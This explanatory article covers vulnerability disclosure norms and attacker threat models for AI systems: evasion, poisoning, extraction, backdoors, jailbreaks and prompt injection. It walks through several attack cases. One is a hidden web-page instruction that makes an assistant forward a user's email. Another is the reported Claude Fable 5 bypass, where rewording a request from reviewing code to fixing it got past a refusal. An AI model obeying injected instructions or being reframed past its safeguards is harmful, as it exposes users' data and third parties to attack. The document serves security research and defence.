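# How AI Security Researchers Disclose Flaws and Model Attackers

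## How software flaws are reported, and how flaws in AI models differ

A software flaw is an unwanted, reproducible behaviour. It becomes a vulnerability when an attacker can use it to break a security goal, such as keeping a customer's files private. Vendors, the companies and projects that can change a product, find some vulnerabilities themselves, and academics, consultants and hobbyists find others. Outsiders usually cannot repair the product, and anything they publish reaches attackers as well as users. Computer security researchers therefore usually practise coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately first and publishes later, by agreement or after a deadline. Machine-learning models, from spam filters to chatbots, also have vulnerabilities, and since at least 2018 researchers have asked how well the same practice suits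 them.

### From discovery to publication

The process starts when someone finds a problem and tests it, either on a dummy application or on the real product. The finder then makes the problem reproducible, with either an input that reliably triggers it or a written account of the set-up and every action. Koch, Hartung and colleagues treat this as a separate step in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*. Engineers struggle to fix a problem they cannot reproduce.

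Next, the finder has to work out who is responsible. Suppose a phone app leaks passwords because of a component made by another firm. The finder might need to tell that firm, the app's developer, the app store and a government agency such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. When Yang and colleagues, one of the teams that Koch and colleagues looked at, found vulnerabilities in many small apps on a Tencent platform, they told Tencent instead of the individual developers. Sometimes there is nobody to tell. Rodler and colleagues, who studied programs on a blockchain, explained that its anonymity made disclosure impossible.

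The report describes the problem and how to reproduce it, and the finder and vendor may exchange questions afterwards. If the vendor does not answer, or if the case concerns many vendors, the finder can bring in a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. In CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the vendor next checks the report, ranks it against the others it has received, and develops and tests a fix. The finder and the vendor then publish an advisory that describes the vulnerability and the remedy. The period between the private report and publication is called the embargo. CERT/CC lists deployment as a separate phase after publication, because attackers can still use the vulnerability until the people who run the software install the fix.

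Academic security researchers treat notifying affected parties as close to obligatory. Koch and colleagues sampled 23 security papers from 2018 to 2025. In 16, the researchers reported notifying every affected party, in one they reported notifying some, and in six they reported no notification.

### Private, full and coordinated disclosure

In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) graphed the danger a vulnerability poses over time. The danger is small while nobody knows of the vulnerability, grows as word spreads, and jumps when someone writes an exploit, a program that lets people with no skill carry out the attack. A patch reduces the danger, but never to zero, because many machines stay unpatched. Schneier called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". People who favour secrecy hope to shrink it by keeping the danger low, while those who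 favour publicity hope to make the vendor patch sooner.

Under private disclosure, the finder tells the vendor about a flaw and never publishes it. (CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* uses the term differently, for a vendor that tells only its own customers.) Attackers learn nothing from the finder, although they may discover the flaw on their own, and the vendor can ignore the report with few consequences. This kind of secrecy was the norm in the early years of networked computing. CERT/CC, which opened in 1988, verified reports, alerted vendors and published once a fix existed. According to Schneier, this removed any urgency, since vendors could avoid publication by never producing a fix. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many vulnerabilities went unfixed for years.

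Full disclosure grew out of frustration with that arrangement. The finder publishes everything at once, typically with working attack code and sometimes without warning the vendor. The movement found an outlet in the Bugtraq mailing list, which flyingpenguin's blog post *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure* dates to 1993. When customers can all read about a flaw, the vendor has a strong reason to fix it quickly, and customers can protect themselves by switching off the affected feature. But attackers read the same list and can use the published details until a patch is ready. Finders also had personal reasons to publish. *Software Vulnerabilities* (Cencini, Yu and Chan, 2005) points out that immediate publication secures the credit before a rival can claim it, and Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* traces how hackers of the 1990s used open publication to establish themselves as employable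 experts.

By 2000 the trade press was covering the dispute over full disclosure. Lemos (2000), in *CERT to disclose software flaws*, reported that the bug hunter Georgi Guninski had given Microsoft only 24 hours' notice of a hole in Internet Explorer. Lemos also reported that Marcus Ranum, the founder of a security company, blamed full disclosure for "armies of script kiddies", attackers who run other people's tools. A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and pointed to Code Red, Nimda and three other malicious programs that followed researchers' demonstrations. Schneier replied that attackers had sometimes known of a hole for months or years before the vendor did, and that a return to secrecy would make vendors slow to act again. Disclosure does help attackers and it does push vendors to act, so the dispute was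 over which effect is larger. Schneier argued his side from experience, without measurements.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. The embargo gives the vendor time to patch before attackers read the details, and the deadline puts pressure on the vendor to act on the report. CERT/CC adopted this approach in October 2000, announcing that it would make vulnerabilities public within 45 days but still withhold attack code. Schneier thought full disclosure had done far more good than harm, but he also wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice, as long as the researchers then published as promised. In 2005, Cencini and colleagues described six different policies and proposals.

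The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products since 2014. In *Google updates disclosure policy after Windows OS X zero day controversy* (2015), Google's security staff cite CERT/CC, Yahoo and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports, as precedents for setting a deadline. Vendors had fixed 154 Project Zero bugs by then, 85% of them within 90 days. Willis (2020), writing for the team, puts the share that met the deadline at 97.7% for 2019 and recalls that some fixes took more than six months around 2014. Both percentages are Google's own, the earlier one leaves out bugs that were still open, and there is no comparison group to show how fast vendors would have fixed the bugs without a deadline.

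*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) comes closer to isolating the effect. It uses records from CERT/CC and the information site SecurityFocus to estimate how likely a vendor that has not yet patched a flaw is to do so at any given moment, and finds that publication raises this likelihood nearly two and a half times. This is decent evidence that publicity leads vendors to patch sooner, but it does not show how many attacks publicity causes in the meantime. CERT/CC also cites work by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang for the view that neither telling everyone at once nor telling no one is best for society. That view does not establish that 45 or 90 days is the right deadline.

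The international standards body ISO later issued a formal standard, ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2014), to guide vendors that receive vulnerability reports from outsiders. The second edition (ISO, 2018) remains current, although ISO marked it for revision in September 2025. In that edition, ISO calls coordination especially important when a vulnerability affects several vendors, a situation that AI makes common.

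### Attacks on AI models

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software bugs, which fit the usual process well enough. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) mentions vulnerability records for TensorFlow and PyTorch, two libraries that programmers use to build models. The harder cases are flaws in the model itself, which learns its behaviour from training data rather than following rules that a programmer wrote.

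To judge how serious an attack is, researchers need a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, know and can do, and what the attack costs them. For example, a seller of fake watches might want to get advertisements past a company's spam filter. The seller has never seen the inside of the filter, can send test messages to their own account, and will give up if a delivered message costs more than it earns. The seller has black-box access, meaning access only to a model's inputs and outputs. A dishonest employee who could read the filter's parameters would have white-box access.

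The watch seller could reword the advertisement until the filter lets it through. This is evasion, which means altering a model's input to cause an error. Poisoning means tampering with the training data. The seller might open hundreds of accounts and mark the advertisements as "not spam", so that the next version of the filter learns to treat them as legitimate. Model extraction means copying a model, or its secrets, through queries. Cattell and colleagues discuss a vulnerability of this kind at Proofpoint, an email security company. An outsider with many example messages, and the scores that Proofpoint's system gave them, could train a model to imitate it. The remedy involved limiting the information that the system gave out.

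Chatbots and AI agents brought two more terms. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce something its safeguards should refuse, such as a request for bomb-making instructions as dialogue for a play. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content the model reads, to make the model act against its user. For example, someone might add invisible instructions to a web page for any AI assistant to forward the user's email to a certain address. If a user then asks an assistant with access to their mailbox to summarize the page, the assistant could send the email.

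### What changes when the flaw is in a model

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether AI needs its own disclosure norm, with evasion and poisoning attacks in mind. They asked whom a researcher should notify, how much notice should come before publication, and what the equivalent of "patching" is for an AI system. They also asked whether everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until someone proves them secure, in which case private notice might be unnecessary. They left these questions for further research. Four features of AI models make it hard to apply the answers from ordinary software.

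One difference is that a model's behaviour can vary between runs. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a jailbreak may work three times in ten, and the finder has to report a success rate instead of the steps for reproducing the flaw that an ordinary bug report would give. Cattell and colleagues add that models have no clear line between an exploited and a non-exploited state, because everyone expects them to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, while a report of an easy method for getting any email past it is valuable. Vendors of hosted models also tend not to show users which version is running, and after a change the finder can no longer reproduce the problem, which makes it hard to prove that it existed.

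A single flaw may also affect many vendors' models. The web edition of CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) includes an extreme case, a notice that covers every classifier trained by gradient descent, because all such classifiers are open to evasion. Gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The algorithm's inventors cannot fix other people's products, and outsiders often cannot tell which products contain such a model, so CERT/CC had no obvious party to notify. Ordinary programs also share components, but a shared component normally has a maintainer. Conversely, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in *Securing AI* (early 2020s) that a vulnerability may exist in only one customer's copy of a model, because vendors often tailor models to each user.

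A flaw in an AI model may also have no specific patch. A programmer can often correct a buffer overflow by changing a few lines of code, but a model that misreads certain images has no faulty line to change. The vendor may have to retrain the model, alter its architecture or narrow its purpose, and CSET found that such repairs often fix the flaw only in part and are expensive or make the model perform much worse. This weakens the case for a deadline, because publicity shortens users' exposure only if it speeds up a fix. Where no fix is available, publication raises the danger, which may then stay high. Schneier himself thought it wrong to publish vulnerabilities in critical systems that nobody can easily fix, such as air traffic control. Publishing is still useful because users who know of a weakness can stop relying on the model for anything important, and CSET recommended informing users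 as well as vendors for roughly this reason.

The last difference is that a vendor cannot recall or patch copies of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. It can only release a better version, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once. Old copies of ordinary software also stay in use, and CERT/CC describes internet-connected devices that must be physically replaced to remove a flaw. But the owner of such a device is usually the potential victim and would want the repair, while the person holding an old copy of an open-weight model with a jailbreak may be the attacker and have good reason to keep it.

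## Describing a realistic attacker

A vendor should judge the urgency of a vulnerability report partly by who could carry out the attack. An attack that requires a copy of the model is less urgent than one that works for anyone with an account. Academic papers on attacks against machine learning often describe the attacker loosely or give the attacker more access than most outsiders have. Researchers have argued over how much this matters since at least 2018, and a 2023 survey of practitioners provides some data for checking their arguments.

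### What a threat model specifies

The seller of fake watches wants people to read the advertisements. Getting the spam filter to make an error is one way to achieve this, but using a stolen account that the email provider trusts might work just as well. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) divides goals by what the attacker damages. An attack on availability makes the whole system too unreliable to use, an attack on integrity produces particular wrong outputs while the rest still works, and an attack on confidentiality copies the model or reveals its training data.

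An attacker's knowledge could include the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the parameters. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found that security researchers use "white-box" and "black-box", the usual labels for the extremes, in conflicting ways. Only some white-box attackers have the training data, and one black-box attacker is described in a single sentence as having both "no access to the target model" and "API access" to it. Apruzzese and colleagues propose dropping the labels and stating, for each component of the system, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero.

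The attacker's access should be described just as precisely, because being able to read a training set is different from being able to write to it. The description should also specify the form of the output the attacker sees. If the filter returns a score, the seller can tell that a new wording helped even when the message was still blocked, but the seller learns much less from each test if they can see only whether the message reached the inbox.

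The model is also just one part of a larger system. The email provider may check the sender's reputation before the message reaches the filter, and may resize or remove images. An attacker who has a perfect copy of the filter but doesn't know about these steps has only limited knowledge of the system.

A usable threat model can still be short. The one for the seller mostly needs a few figures, such as these invented ones: one advertisement in a hundred has to reach an inbox, the seller can send 200 test messages a day, and a delivered advertisement may cost no more than a cent. It should also state that the seller knows the filter reads text and sender addresses, and that the seller can see only which test messages arrive.

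Researchers often measure what an attack requires by counting queries alone, which can be misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack on a hosted language model takes 100,000 queries of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the vendor charges $1 per million tokens. The 50 million tokens would cost $50, which almost anyone could afford. But if the vendor closes accounts after about 500 such queries, the attacker needs 200 accounts. If each one takes a $2 phone number and five minutes to set up, the accounts add $400 and nearly 17 hours of work. An attack that needed only 400 queries could be run from a single account.

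### Attackers who have no need to be subtle

Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, models that name what is in a picture. Researchers had found that a change too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer, and many papers proposed defences. In the usual set-up, the attacker receives a random image x with the correct label y, and looks for a change δ that makes the model f wrong:

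f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for example the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is a limit the researcher sets. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers that followed these rules, many of which gave security as the motive. They then looked for a real attacker who would have to obey the rules, but could not find a compelling case in which the change had to be invisible.

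Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Several papers had instead imagined someone who subtly alters the sign so that the cars misread it. Stop signs also blow down in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers are on the streamer's side and will put up with obvious cropping. Spammers and malware authors can write whatever they like, rather than starting from a random example, as long as the advertisement is readable or the program still does its damage. A thief with a stolen phone has even more freedom and can show the face-recognition camera anything.

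Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for a standard set of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence within its own rules, but when the researchers altered the background of each image and left the digit readable, the defended model got every image wrong. They also drew a line at a random angle across the digits, with no knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

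An even simpler option, which they called the "test set attack", is to submit ordinary images and wait for the model to make a mistake. Many of the defences they reviewed made this easier by increasing the error rate on ordinary images.

This is a strong argument against calling such defences security measures, although Gilmer and colleagues described their scenarios as sketches and had not studied the products in detail. It is a weaker argument against the research itself. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, recorded a partly different view in the same paper. He thought that work on tiny changes could be useful basic research, and that the number of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models.

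### Cheap tricks and layered defences

Gilmer and colleagues objected that researchers imagined an attacker with too little freedom over the input. Apruzzese and colleagues, who included staff at Meta and the security company Norton, objected that the imagined attacker knew too much and put in too much effort. Their title refers to the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's output. Many published attacks depend on the gradient, and calculating it directly requires the model's parameters.

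Their first piece of evidence is a description of how Facebook stops spam. One layer looks for automated activity, another checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and another looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast. A classifier examines the content only after these checks. Researchers usually attack the classifier, but a spammer has to get past every layer and often cannot tell which one blocked a post. The standard black-box method sends thousands of test queries in a short time, which the automation layer is designed to stop.

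Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for sophisticated attacks in the records of a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool it. The tricks were simple, such as changing the styling of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). None of these requires a gradient, though the researchers accepted that they could not rule one out from the finished page. In slides presented in 2023, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about the question in their title. The choice of pages is also a weakness, because an attack good enough to make the detector confident that a page was harmless would not have been marked uncertain.

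Query counts are a poor measure of an attacker's effort, as a 2021 phishing contest shows. Contestants had to get ten pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked, and ties went to whoever used the fewest queries. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with 320 won, but it had two people and finished on day 42, while the team with 608 was one person who finished on day 12. The winners wrote on Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, that they first considered copying the detectors, a method that takes many queries. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated most of its work, so it may have put in the least effort, though the records do not show how many hours anyone worked.

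Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems, and 27% did not mention cost. According to the slides, only three gave the cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues recommended that researchers first estimate what an attack costs and earns the attacker, use that to judge how likely the attack is, and only then consider the damage and the cost of a defence.

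Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out what this means for a company. Hardening a model against attack usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy that the hardened model gives up. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the hardened model errs on attacks no more often than on anything else, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models then break even when

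z = A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, hardening it is worthwhile only if doing so lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not bother. But the result depends heavily on the threat model. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, hardening is worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy by nearly 48 points.

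### What companies let outsiders do

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked directly on AI models or their data to find out how many companies give outsiders the access that researchers assume. They recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media, Slack and LinkedIn between April and July 2023. Just over half had models in production. Each respondent described one project, including whether a third party could obtain the training data or parameters, submit inputs, or see outputs.

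The researchers compared the answers with what the six most studied attacks require. Three of these are poisoning, evasion and model extraction, which they call model stealing. A backdoor attack, like poisoning, usually works through the training data. It teaches the model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears, such as a particular sticker in a photograph. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data, and attribute inference uses the model's parameters to deduce properties of that data.

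About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs but gave them neither the training data nor the parameters. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders none of this access, and 7.4% let them submit inputs but not see the outputs. Another quarter left at least one of the questions about access blank.

Every attack was possible against some respondents' systems, but the share of respondents exposed varied widely by attack. Between 34% and 38% gave outsiders the access needed for black-box evasion, model stealing or membership inference, compared with 4.1% (about 11 people) for white-box evasion and just under 5% for backdoors and attribute inference. Only 6.6% let outsiders access their training data, the direct way to poison a model.

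Attackers may also reach training data indirectly, by altering public sources before a company collects from them. Researchers had overestimated how much data an attacker could alter this way. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 described attacks that altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three described attacks that altered more. Among the respondents, 30.3% used no public data and 20.4% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources, while the 10–30% range was the least common. The share an attacker could alter is usually smaller still, because one person can seldom alter everything that a company collects from the internet. However, 48.1% of respondents took a third-party model and trained it further on their own data, so someone could plant a backdoor in the original model without touching the company's data.

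The mismatch over queries was similar. The table compares the number of queries that respondents allowed outsiders with the number that published attacks needed. The counts of papers come from two earlier reviews.

| Queries | Respondents allowing this many | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
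| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Most of the attacks fall in the middle rows, where there are few respondents. An attack that needs more than 100,000 queries would be practical against at most 17% of the models, nearly all of which have no query limit. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an evasion attack needing fewer than 100 queries could work against 29% to 44%. They therefore urge researchers to aim for small query budgets and to study attackers who can submit inputs but see no outputs. A company that allows unlimited queries can easily add a limit, so an attack that depends on unlimited queries may not stay practical for long.

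Respondents who knew more about AI security did not restrict access more tightly than the others. More than half also worked with inputs of at most 1,000 features, much smaller than the photographs in many research datasets.

The finding that all six attacks apply means only that, for each attack, someone in the sample gave outsiders the necessary access. The survey did not test whether an attack would succeed or whether anyone would profit from it. The answers are self-reported, and three quarters of the companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America. The researchers did not recruit people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the results have little bearing on jailbreaks or prompt injection. Exposure could also be greater than respondents believed, because an intruder may have access that the company never meant to give. Still, a third of models were exposed to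 black-box evasion and 4% to white-box evasion, and even considerable error in these figures would not eliminate the difference.

### When to assume a strong attacker

Researchers have good reason to test against attackers who know everything, because such an attacker can do whatever a less informed one can by ignoring the extra information. A defence that withstands every possible white-box attack will therefore withstand every black-box attack under the same limits on the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes this argument and adds that withstanding black-box attacks does not guarantee withstanding white-box ones. Gilmer and colleagues used the same logic to catch faulty experiments. If a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker, the researchers probably failed to find the best attack.

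Weak tests have often made defences look secure when they weren't. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that seemed to work because they stopped the usual gradient-based methods from finding successful attack inputs. Such inputs still existed, and the researchers used modified methods to bypass seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference.

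The other reason is that secrets leak. Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. An employee may take the parameters to a new job, or the company may decide to publish them. Outsiders can also train a substitute model and look for inputs that fool both it and the original. If a company built on a public model, as some in the survey may have, the attacker can download that model too.

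Attackers may not need the gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to Apruzzese and colleagues by suggesting that an attacker could make random changes, keep whichever worked best and repeat, which is much the same search without calculating a gradient. However, the attacker would have to query the detector repeatedly. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that network intrusion detection systems are not built for outsiders to query, and considers simple changes made blindly the more practical threat.

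White-box access is therefore the right assumption for testing a defence that has to last. It is also realistic for an open-weight model, or where the threat model includes an insider who can copy the parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves thought it appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of input that the researchers tested, as the altered backgrounds showed. A defence that withstands slight changes to each pixel by an attacker who knows every parameter can still fail when someone with no knowledge of the model draws a line across the picture.

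A successful attack in worst-case testing does not support a claim of practical danger. Such testing sets an upper limit on what weaker attackers can achieve, and a successful white-box attack shows only that this limit is high. An outsider facing a private model behind several other checks might achieve far less. To claim that a product's users are at risk, researchers need to run the attack with an outsider's access, or develop it on a substitute and show that it also works on the real product. In the invented example above, they would use accounts that close after 500 queries and report how many accounts and hours the attack took.

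## Attacker assumptions for chatbots and AI agents

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a mailbox, emails a user's tax return to an outside address. The agent worked correctly if the user asked it to send the return to their accountant, but if the instruction came from hidden text on a web page, the agent sent the return to a stranger. The output is the same in both cases, so a researcher who reports only the output has not yet shown a vulnerability.

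Researchers who study attacks on chatbots and agents have to say who the victim is and what the attacker could have done without the model. Those who studied image classifiers rarely had to, because a misread stop sign is an error no matter who altered the sign. For chatbots and agents, the answers differ a lot depending on whether the attacker is a user who jailbreaks a hosted model, a third party who injects instructions into something an agent reads, or someone who downloads an open-weight model and modifies it.

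### Three attackers compared

| | Jailbreak by a user | Prompt injection by a third party | Modified open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Someone outside the session, the vendor, or nobody | The agent's user | Someone elsewhere, or nobody |
| What the attacker controls | Their own prompts | Some of the text the agent reads | The parameters and all the software around them |
| What the attacker gains | Help that the vendor withholds | The user's access and permissions | Help without refusals, logs or account bans |
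| What to compare it with | Search engines, textbooks, other models | Phishing and other attacks on the same person | Open-weight models that already lack safeguards |
| What a paper should show | The answer works and adds to what those tools offer | An ordinary task on the real product ends in harm | The cost of the change and the abilities that survive it |

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets what they asked for. Any victim is a third party, such as the owner of a server that the user later breaks into, and often there is no victim. A chatbot coaxed into explaining how a pin tumbler lock works gives the user only information they could find in a library book. An answer that let a beginner break into a bank's network would be more serious.

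Papers on jailbreaks commonly report the share of forbidden requests that the model answered. This figure doesn't show whether the answers were correct or whether the user could have found them elsewhere. The count itself may also be unreliable, because researchers often have another language model judge the answers. *Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, warns that such judgements need outside checks.

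Sometimes the vendor is the victim. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, describes a paper on stealing the hidden reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return to customers in encrypted form. The researchers gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, then jailbroke the weaker model to make it write the reasoning out. Comparing the output with search engine results would be pointless, because the secret was the vendor's own. The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them.

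In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker gains the use of the user's mailbox, files or payment card, even if the text the model produces is innocuous. The attack should be compared with whatever else the attacker could do to the same person, such as sending a phishing message, and it is worse than phishing if it works without the person clicking on anything. Whether other agents can also send email is irrelevant. A researcher needs to show that an outsider could get the text in front of the agent, that the user was doing something ordinary at the time, and that the harmful action went through on the real product with its confirmation steps switched on. Pasting the hostile instruction into one's own chat window does not show any of these things.

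The same success rate also has different consequences for different attackers. Suppose an attack works one time in ten. A jailbreaker can keep trying, and has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, unless the vendor closes the account first. Someone who plants an injection on a web page may get only one attempt per visitor and never see the result, but if 1,000 agents read the page, about 100 will follow the injected instructions. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude Opus 4 withstood 71% of injection attacks, or 89% with extra safeguards. Willison found these results unimpressive because he considers even 99% a failing grade in application security.

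Success rates also depend heavily on wording. Willison summarises research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who wrote attacks in the style of a model's internal reasoning. These attacks succeeded 61% of the time on average, but only 10% after the researchers reworded them to look less like such reasoning. A low success rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe.

An attacker who has an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, so a prompt that gets past its refusals adds little to what they can already do. They also avoid any filters and monitoring that a vendor would run outside the model. But if the modified model is no better at the dangerous task than models that already lack safeguards, the attacker has gained nothing. A paper should report how much money and computing time the modification took, and how many training examples. It should also test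 the modified model on the dangerous task, because retraining can damage a model's abilities. If the attacker instead plants a backdoor and passes the model on, the victims are the people who install it, and the paper has to explain why they would.

### JailbreakBench and the unrestricted attacker

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for comparing jailbreaks and defences across 100 kinds of misuse. They chose not to restrict the attacker, so researchers can submit prompts written by hand, found through black-box queries, calculated from a model's parameters, or developed on one model and transferred to another.

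This makes sense for a benchmark whose purpose is to test defences. Image researchers could set a limit ε on the size of a change, but a chatbot user may type anything, so prompts have no natural limit. A rule about access would also have excluded some of the strongest attacks, and a defence meant to last should be tested against those. The result is a single open collection of prompts that other researchers can rerun on both old and new models.

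The drawback is that the benchmark lists success rates for very different attackers side by side. An attack that needs a model's gradients appears next to a template copied from a website. The entries record the type of access and the number of queries, so a careful reader can separate them, but people are less likely to do so when attacks are ranked by success rate. The benchmark also covers only the user who jailbreaks a model, and it counts an attack as successful even if the answer adds nothing to what a web search would find. Its scores are a reasonable measure of how well a model's refusals hold up, but a vendor can't use them to decide which jailbreak to fix first.

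### Papers that do not identify the model

A description of an attack also has to identify its target, and papers on language models do this badly. For a study presented in February 2026 at NDSS, a leading security conference, Evertz and colleagues searched four security and four software engineering conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024 in which a language model was essential to the method. They found 72, of which 38 examined the security or safety of the models themselves and the rest used models for jobs such as finding bugs. Two members of a team of 15 independently reviewed each paper against written guidelines and then discussed their differences, and a larger group decided the hardest cases.

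The reviewers looked for nine pitfalls. Five concern data: unchecked text from the internet, unchecked labels written by a model, test data that leaked into training, training on other models' output, and reliance on patterns unrelated to the task. Two concern prompts: those too long for the model to read in full, and those too vague or rigid to test it fairly. The last two are applying findings from one model to others without testing them (the "surrogate fallacy") and giving too little detail to identify the model ("model ambiguity").

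Every paper in the study had at least one of the nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfall instances. None of the nine pitfalls is a missing or implausible attacker, so the study doesn't measure how many papers state a proper threat model. But the surrogate fallacy and model ambiguity both affect what a paper can claim about an attack.

Model ambiguity was the most common pitfall, fully present in 53 papers and partly present in another nine, none of which acknowledged it. A name such as "GPT-4" can refer to several snapshots, and vendors often harden a model without renaming it. Evertz and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating a published experiment that used "GPT-4" to detect hateful tweets. One snapshot detected 82% of them and another only 41%.

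They also hid a secret key in each model's instructions and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 types of attack. The success rate varied between snapshots sold under the same name, most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also varied between copies of the same open-weight model, because people often compress these models to run on cheaper hardware. Heavily compressed copies, with two or three bits per parameter, appeared more vulnerable than lightly compressed ones.

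Results from a small open-weight model may not hold for a larger commercial one. Assuming that they do is an example of the surrogate fallacy, which affected 34 papers at least in part (including one probable case). Only five papers discussed it. Twenty-three papers had problems with their prompts. Evertz and colleagues note that a vague instruction such as "You are a helpful AI assistant" may hide vulnerabilities that a better test would reveal.

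Two caveats apply to the finding that every paper had a pitfall. Some pitfalls are unavoidable when a vendor keeps its training data secret, as Evertz and colleagues accept, and the sample ends in 2024. However, researchers can record the model snapshot and the date with almost no effort.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market because of one reported jailbreak. The two sides disagreed mainly about what the jailbreak gave an attacker.

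Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos only to trusted partners, but released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past the safeguards.

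*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and also spoke to the Treasury secretary. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

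Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes clear that Amazon's researchers wrote the document behind this decision, though *The Atlantic* called it the White House's report. Much of what the public knows of its contents comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-authored the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her.

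In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code", and the researchers then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. That code may be one of these test scripts, because testing a patch often requires triggering the flaw.

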